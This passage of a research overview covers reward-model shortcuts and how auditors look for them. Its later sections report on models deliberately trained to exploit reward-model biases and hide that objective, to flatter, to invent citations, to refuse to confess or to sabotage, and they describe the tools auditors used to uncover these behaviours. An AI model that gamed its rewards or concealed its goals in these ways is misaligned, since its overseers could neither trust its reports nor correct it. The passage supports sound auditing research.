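| For lists in how-to guides | Context: steps have an order | Context: absent on mixed prompts | Context, for similar prompts | Context, for most people | No objection |
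| For apologetic refusals of unsafe requests | Refusal: context; apology: spurious | Context, if harmless requests are exempt | Reverses on LMArena | Spurious, by LMArena votes | Context |
| Against sustainability in travel advice | Spurious if the user asked about it | Spurious if equal for all questions | Spurious: varies by country and politics | Context: annotators chose this way | Disputed |
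| For invented official quotations | Spurious: they are false | Unclear: found on one topic | Spurious: true quotations may help, false ones don't | Spurious, if readers check | Spurious |
| For "goblin", compared with "frog" | "Goblin": spurious; "frog": usually context | "Goblin": context only under the Nerdy prompt | "Goblin": spurious outside that prompt | "Goblin": spurious, by users' complaints | No objection |

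The invented quotations are the easiest case because no criterion gives a good reason to reward them. Developers can remove a preference for them without first agreeing on a definition of "spurious".

For refusals, avoiding harm conflicts with matching human preferences. A reward model that penalizes refusals correctly predicts LMArena users' choices. By reversing 1,000 of those votes, Movva and colleagues therefore put safety ahead of the voters' preferences, which is defensible but corrects the people as well as the model. Apologies often accompany refusals in RewardBench 2, so the benchmark's labels can't show whether the apology itself deserves any reward. Scoring the same refusal with and without an apology would show whether a reward model rewards the apology.

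Whether it makes sense to penalize a feature depends partly on how the feature is described. It would make sense to penalize "brings up an unrequested topic" in almost any answer. "Emphasizes sustainability" describes many of the same responses, but penalizing it would be wrong when someone asks for a sustainable hotel.

"Goblin" and "frog" differ in how the model used them. OpenAI kept "frog" because most uses of it were legitimate. Counting the words or measuring their correlation with the reward would not have shown that.

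### The criterion behind each search

The searches differ in what they count as a fault, and most don't present this as a choice between criteria.

| Search | What counts as a fault | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | An LLM judge prefers the version without the attribute | Human-likeness, with a judge in place of people |
| RewardExplainer | The behavior raises the score where the model and the human label disagree | Human-likeness |
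| BiasScope | The judge chooses the wrong answer more often | Relevance: only correctness should count |
| UNMASK | A pattern predicts the label and GPT-4o thinks the task doesn't require it | Single-feature rule, limited by relevance |
| Preference instability | The preference reverses although the meaning stays the same | Counterfactual invariance |
| Removing images from reward models | Wording alone predicts the label | Relevance of the image |
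| SpurLens | A cue makes the model report an absent object | Feature alone triggers the prediction |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Nothing: it lists all features that predict choices | Left to the reader |

*UNMASK* formally defines any association between an attribute and a label as spurious, which would include the word "terrible" in negative film reviews. However, it asks GPT-4o only for patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task, so GPT-4o judges relevance before any statistical test begins.

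The causal test measures whether a model uses a pattern, not whether it should. It found no sign that BERT relied on words such as "terrible", and the researchers said this was the right result because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. But a good classifier should respond to "terrible", and if BERT had done so strongly enough, *UNMASK* would have reported the word as a shortcut.

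The choice of criterion also changes which biases a search reports. The reward for "Hope this helps!" in answers about Python would be a clear shortcut if the criterion were relevance, but Wang and colleagues' search left it out because the judge showed no preference for or against the phrase.

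## Searching large models: cost, coverage and blind audits

After deciding what counts as a fault, a developer still has to find the features that qualify. A general-purpose model answers questions on almost any subject and in many languages, and a shortcut may affect only a few subjects or languages. Each test is more expensive on a larger model, but the number of tests usually affects the total cost more.

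### Scoring every possible answer

A search can work without hypotheses when the answers are very short. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This ranks all the one-token answers to that prompt, so the search can't miss any preference among them.

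The group had already compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". In the new study, they tested ten reward models on 54 prompts, using lists of words that experts had sorted by the values they express. When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The language models showed the same difference before they were trained as reward models. A search of the preference data alone, such as Movva and colleagues', would miss a preference that comes from the underlying language model.

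One of the published rankings covers 85,517 tokens. The table shows what longer answers would require for a single prompt if a computer scores 1,000 answers per second.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 85,517 | 86 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 7.3 billion | 85 days |
| 3 tokens | 625 trillion | about 20,000 years |

An invented quotation or a checklist takes dozens of tokens. For answers of ordinary length, researchers therefore have to propose features and test them.

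### The cost of testing hypotheses

Suppose a researcher tests an attribute on counterfactual pairs and measures how much it changes the reward. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = ((z_α + z_β) / d)²

Here d is the average change in reward divided by the standard deviation of the changes. z_α depends on the significance level, and z_β on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of size d. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. If d is 0.2, a fairly small effect, the test requires 155 pairs.

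With 1,000 hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.005%. This raises z_α to 3.89 and the number of pairs to 560 per hypothesis.

| Hypotheses | Pairs per hypothesis | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 |
| 10 | 292 | 2,920 |
| 100 | 427 | 42,700 |
| 1,000 | 560 | 560,000 |
| 20,000 | 731 | 14.6 million |

Testing 1,000 hypotheses instead of one requires only 3.6 times as much data per test, but there are 1,000 times as many tests. The last row shows the data needed to test 1,000 attributes separately on each of 20 topics. Averaging over the topics would require less data, but it would hide preferences like the one for triple spaces. Halving the effect size to 0.1 would quadruple every figure in the last two columns.

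Testing in two stages reduces the number of pairs needed. The researcher could first test each of 1,000 attributes on 155 pairs at the ordinary 5% level, which about 50 attributes with no real effect would pass by chance. If 60 passed in all, retesting them on new pairs with a Bonferroni correction would take about 400 pairs each. The total would be about 179,000 pairs instead of 560,000. But a real effect would have to pass both tests, so the chance of detecting it would fall from 80% to 64%.

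Wang and colleagues save more by dropping most candidates early, but a real bias that happens to look weak in its first small batch may never reach validation.

Each pair also requires a rewrite, two reward scores and, in most of these searches, a verdict from an LLM judge. The judge was the main expense for Wang and colleagues, who expect falling prices to ease the problem. They also looked for sparse autoencoder features that raise the reward undesirably, but their first experiments were less fruitful.

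Lai and colleagues ruled out closed models for BiasScope because of fees and delays, and a lack of computing power limited them to four rounds, although most judges were yielding few new biases by then. Validation alone required 48 × 620 = 29,760 rewritten pairs for the 48 biases accepted for their smallest judge, not counting the candidates that failed.

Cheaper models would lower the price of each pair but wouldn't help find an attribute that no one proposes, such as one that almost none of the sampled answers have. A short list of findings is weak evidence that a large model has few shortcuts. BiasScope, for example, accepted fewer biases in its larger Qwen2.5 judges, although those judges were no less affected.

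### BEE: reading shortcuts from a classifier's weights

Some methods look for shortcuts by examining a model's mistakes, so they need counterexamples, which are test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose a classifier labels any picture of a firefighter as a fire truck. If every firefighter in the test set is standing next to a fire truck, the classifier will make no mistakes that reveal the shortcut.

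Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid this problem with BEE, a method that examines how training changes a classifier's weights. BEE starts from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. For images, they mostly used CLIP, which embeds pictures and words in the same space, so a photo of a fire truck lands close to the words "fire truck".

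1. **Collect concepts.** A captioning model describes the training images, and software extracts key phrases from the captions.
2. **Filter.** A language model and a dictionary database remove phrases that name or describe one of the classes. "Firemen" stays, because it isn't a class in the ImageNet collection.
3. **Train.** A simple classifier learns a list of weights for each class. Each list starts as the embedding of the class name, and training moves it towards whatever helps to predict the class.
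4. **Rank.** BEE compares each remaining phrase with the trained weights.

The score for phrase c and class k is

s = w_k·c − (the smallest w_j·c for any class j)

where w_k is the list of weights for class k, and w_k·c measures its similarity to the embedding of the phrase. For example, if "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire truck weights and 0.05 to those of the least similar class, its score is 0.25. If "outdoors" also has a similarity of 0.30 to the fire truck weights but at least 0.28 to every other class, its score is at most 0.02. BEE keeps the phrases at the top of the ranking, up to the point where the scores level off.

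To test the results, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of several prompts, with and without a concept that BEE had found. They checked the images by hand.

| Animal in the image | Added concept | Recognized without it | Recognized with it | Wrong class predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck: 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster: 37.2% |
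| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword: 36.6% |

Recognition may have dropped partly because the animal is smaller or less prominent when the image contains something else. Predictions of a class that is absent from the image are better evidence. The firemen are the clearest case, because the other errors could come from visual resemblance. Shrimp look like lobsters, and a newspaper page can look like a crossword. Classifiers trained on ImageNet without CLIP also did worse on peafowl when firemen were present. ResNet-50 recognized 30.1% of the peafowl and Swin-B 81.5%, compared with 100% without the firemen. This suggests that the shortcut comes mainly from ImageNet and not from CLIP.

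BEE also works on text. In notes from chest examinations, it linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note raised the classifier's miss rate on notes that did report a finding by 2.2 percentage points.

The method takes little compute because it compares phrases with weights instead of testing each phrase on edited examples. Preparing the ImageNet data took 12 hours, after which each additional foundation model needed about two minutes of training to analyze.

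Păduraru and colleagues also used BEE's concepts to repair classifiers trained on data without counterexamples. Penalizing these concepts raised accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs from 43.2% to 57.9%, while penalizing random concepts raised it only to 46.6%. The same repair made almost no difference on celebrity portraits.

### Why a reward model is a harder target

BEE relies on class names and on comparing each class with all the others, but a reward model has no classes. Training the fire truck classifier can start from the words "fire truck", but no phrase describes a good response to every prompt. A reward model also produces only a single number, and without other classes for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the model rewards a phrase or the phrase simply resembles most text.

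Filtering would also be difficult, because whether a list or an apology belongs in a response depends on the prompt, whereas a firefighter is never part of a fire truck. Text classifiers already have this problem. The shortcuts that BEE reported for offensive comments include "troll" and "hate", which can be reasonable signs that a comment is offensive.

The embeddings are a further obstacle, because a picture of a firefighter has an embedding near that of the word "firefighter", but a response containing an invented quotation may not have one near that of the words "invented quotation". Developers could train a simple reward model on text embeddings and compare its weights with the embeddings of phrases, but this model would miss some of what an ordinary reward model learns, as Movva and colleagues' regression on embeddings did.

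### A blind audit of a model that exploits reward models

In a blind audit, researchers give a model a fault and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an audit in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model.

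Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the model acquired its objective:

1. It trained on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to one, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish.
2. It trained to act on most of these biases in its own answers. The researchers held out five to see whether it would act on them anyway.
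3. It trained to hide the objective when questioned.

In the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, this training also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often. The model was therefore using what it had learned about reward models from the documents to decide how to answer, not just repeating separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. The work could take tens of researcher-hours and still fail.

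Marks and colleagues described two ways to get around the model's concealment. When they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of the resulting texts revealed information about the biases. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. They also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the synthetic documents.

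When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried the two sampling methods on their replication, both almost always failed. A general-purpose sparse autoencoder was more promising. Among its 20 most active features, they found one that responded where the model applied a bias, such as adding a country's population in parentheses or recommending a movie, but in ordinary text it responded mostly to technical and scientific content. The researchers already knew the biases when they recognized the pattern, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know them.

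The teams had to discover the model's objective, and could succeed after noticing only a few of the 52 biases. The result therefore gives little evidence of how completely an audit covers a model's habits. The biases were also invented, and the teams investigated a language model that acted on them rather than a reward model that had them.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the replicated model with the original Llama model to look for traces of the 52 biases. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that determines how likely the token is to come next. One pass produces all the logits, so it is practical to compare the two models on every possible next token, whereas a reward model has to score each possible answer separately.

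The method runs both models on ordinary text unrelated to the biases. At each position, it records the tokens whose logits increase most in the tuned model, then counts how often each token is recorded. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each, and the top 100 tokens per position.

The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin", and several chemical elements. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases without prompting the model about any of them.

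A token usually identifies the subject of a bias but not the rule. "Chocolate" might lead an auditor to ask for recipes and notice what was wrong with them. "Math" corresponds to a supposed preference for reassuring users that math can be difficult, which is hard to guess from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to biases using the full list of biases, so an auditor without the list would probably identify fewer.

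The choice of text also affects which biases a search finds. Spanish and multilingual texts revealed a bias about color words in Spanish answers, and math problems revealed one about writing probabilities as odds.

The training documents also probably make this test easier than a real search, because they repeatedly mention the subjects of the biases. Preference data doesn't describe the shortcuts models learn from it. The method should work best on habits tied to particular words, and comparing successive versions of OpenAI's models would probably have turned up "goblin". A tendency to agree with users would be less obvious in single tokens.

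### Auditing agents

An AI agent can repeat a blind audit from the same starting point, which a human team can't do once it has learned the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and inspect its activations. The agent found the hidden objective in the model from the Marks audit in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

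Repeated attempts alone could explain an improvement of this size. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time. The remaining difficulty is telling which agent is right.

Searching the training data and inspecting the activations were both key to success, and an outside auditor often can't do either. Anthropic had also used the same model while developing the agent, so the 42% figure may be too high for an unfamiliar model. A second agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

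AuditBench extends such tests to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, each in four versions. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Some of the behaviors, including flattery, deference to mistaken users and invented citations, resemble the effects of reward shortcuts.

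An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of investigations that found the behavior.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
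| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

An investigation counts as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses is right, with no penalty for the other nine. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was correct.

The first three tools in the table helped only when a second model wrote the prompts. Left to itself, the agent often didn't use the tools or used them badly. It didn't try plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations where it could have. The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One behavior made the model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

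Agents reliably found behaviors that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, but had more trouble with behaviors that depend on context. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. Following up on this clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

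How a model acquired its behavior mattered as much as the tools. For models trained on documents, plain-text continuation with varied prompts succeeded 83% to 87% of the time. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate for that group was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Reward shortcuts are also learned from examples rather than descriptions, so the results for models trained on conversations are probably more relevant.

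### Newer tools on the same models

Researchers reported higher success rates later in 2026, mostly on the easier models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presented a better way to steer activations towards honesty. With this method, the agent found the behavior 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. But the test covered only models trained on documents, and plain-text continuation had already worked about as well on those.

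*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small addition to a model that makes the model report the behaviors it has learned. This method outperformed all the others in a comparison on AuditBench.

In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reported that its method worked on all seven of the AuditBench models it tested, a result consistent with a true success rate as low as about 65%. The researchers had started with 13 models based on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the Llama model in the main benchmark. Before testing their method, they checked whether each model showed its planted behavior in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Six models failed this check. An agent may fail to find a behavior in such a model because the model seldom shows it.

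All these tests use behaviors that researchers planted, usually one per model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that behaviors planted through such narrow training may leave clearer traces than problems that develop more gradually. A model trained on a reward model's scores may pick up many weak habits at once, and no one has a complete list of them to check an audit against.

### What laboratories publish about their own searches

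Laboratories have begun to test their own audits. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial of the methods Anthropic uses to audit models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The trial also provides little evidence about finding reward shortcuts, which are usually less conspicuous than sabotage and may look like good answers.

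Anthropic also used its parallel-conversation agent on Claude 4. The agent found behaviors, including a "spiritual bliss" state, that the company described in the system card, a report published with the model. Finding such a behavior in a finished model doesn't show which reward, if any, encouraged it.

In its goblin investigation, OpenAI traced a habit to a particular reward signal, but it left out so many of the underlying numbers that outsiders can't estimate which other habits the same comparison would have missed. OpenAI has also published ARGO, whose rubrics tend to omit rare preferences.

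Wang and colleagues recommend routinely running automated audits while developing a reward model. The developer could then correct a bias before training another model on its scores. For others to judge an audit's coverage, the developer would have to publish the kinds of prompt it included, the number of candidates it tested and the smallest effect it could reliably detect.
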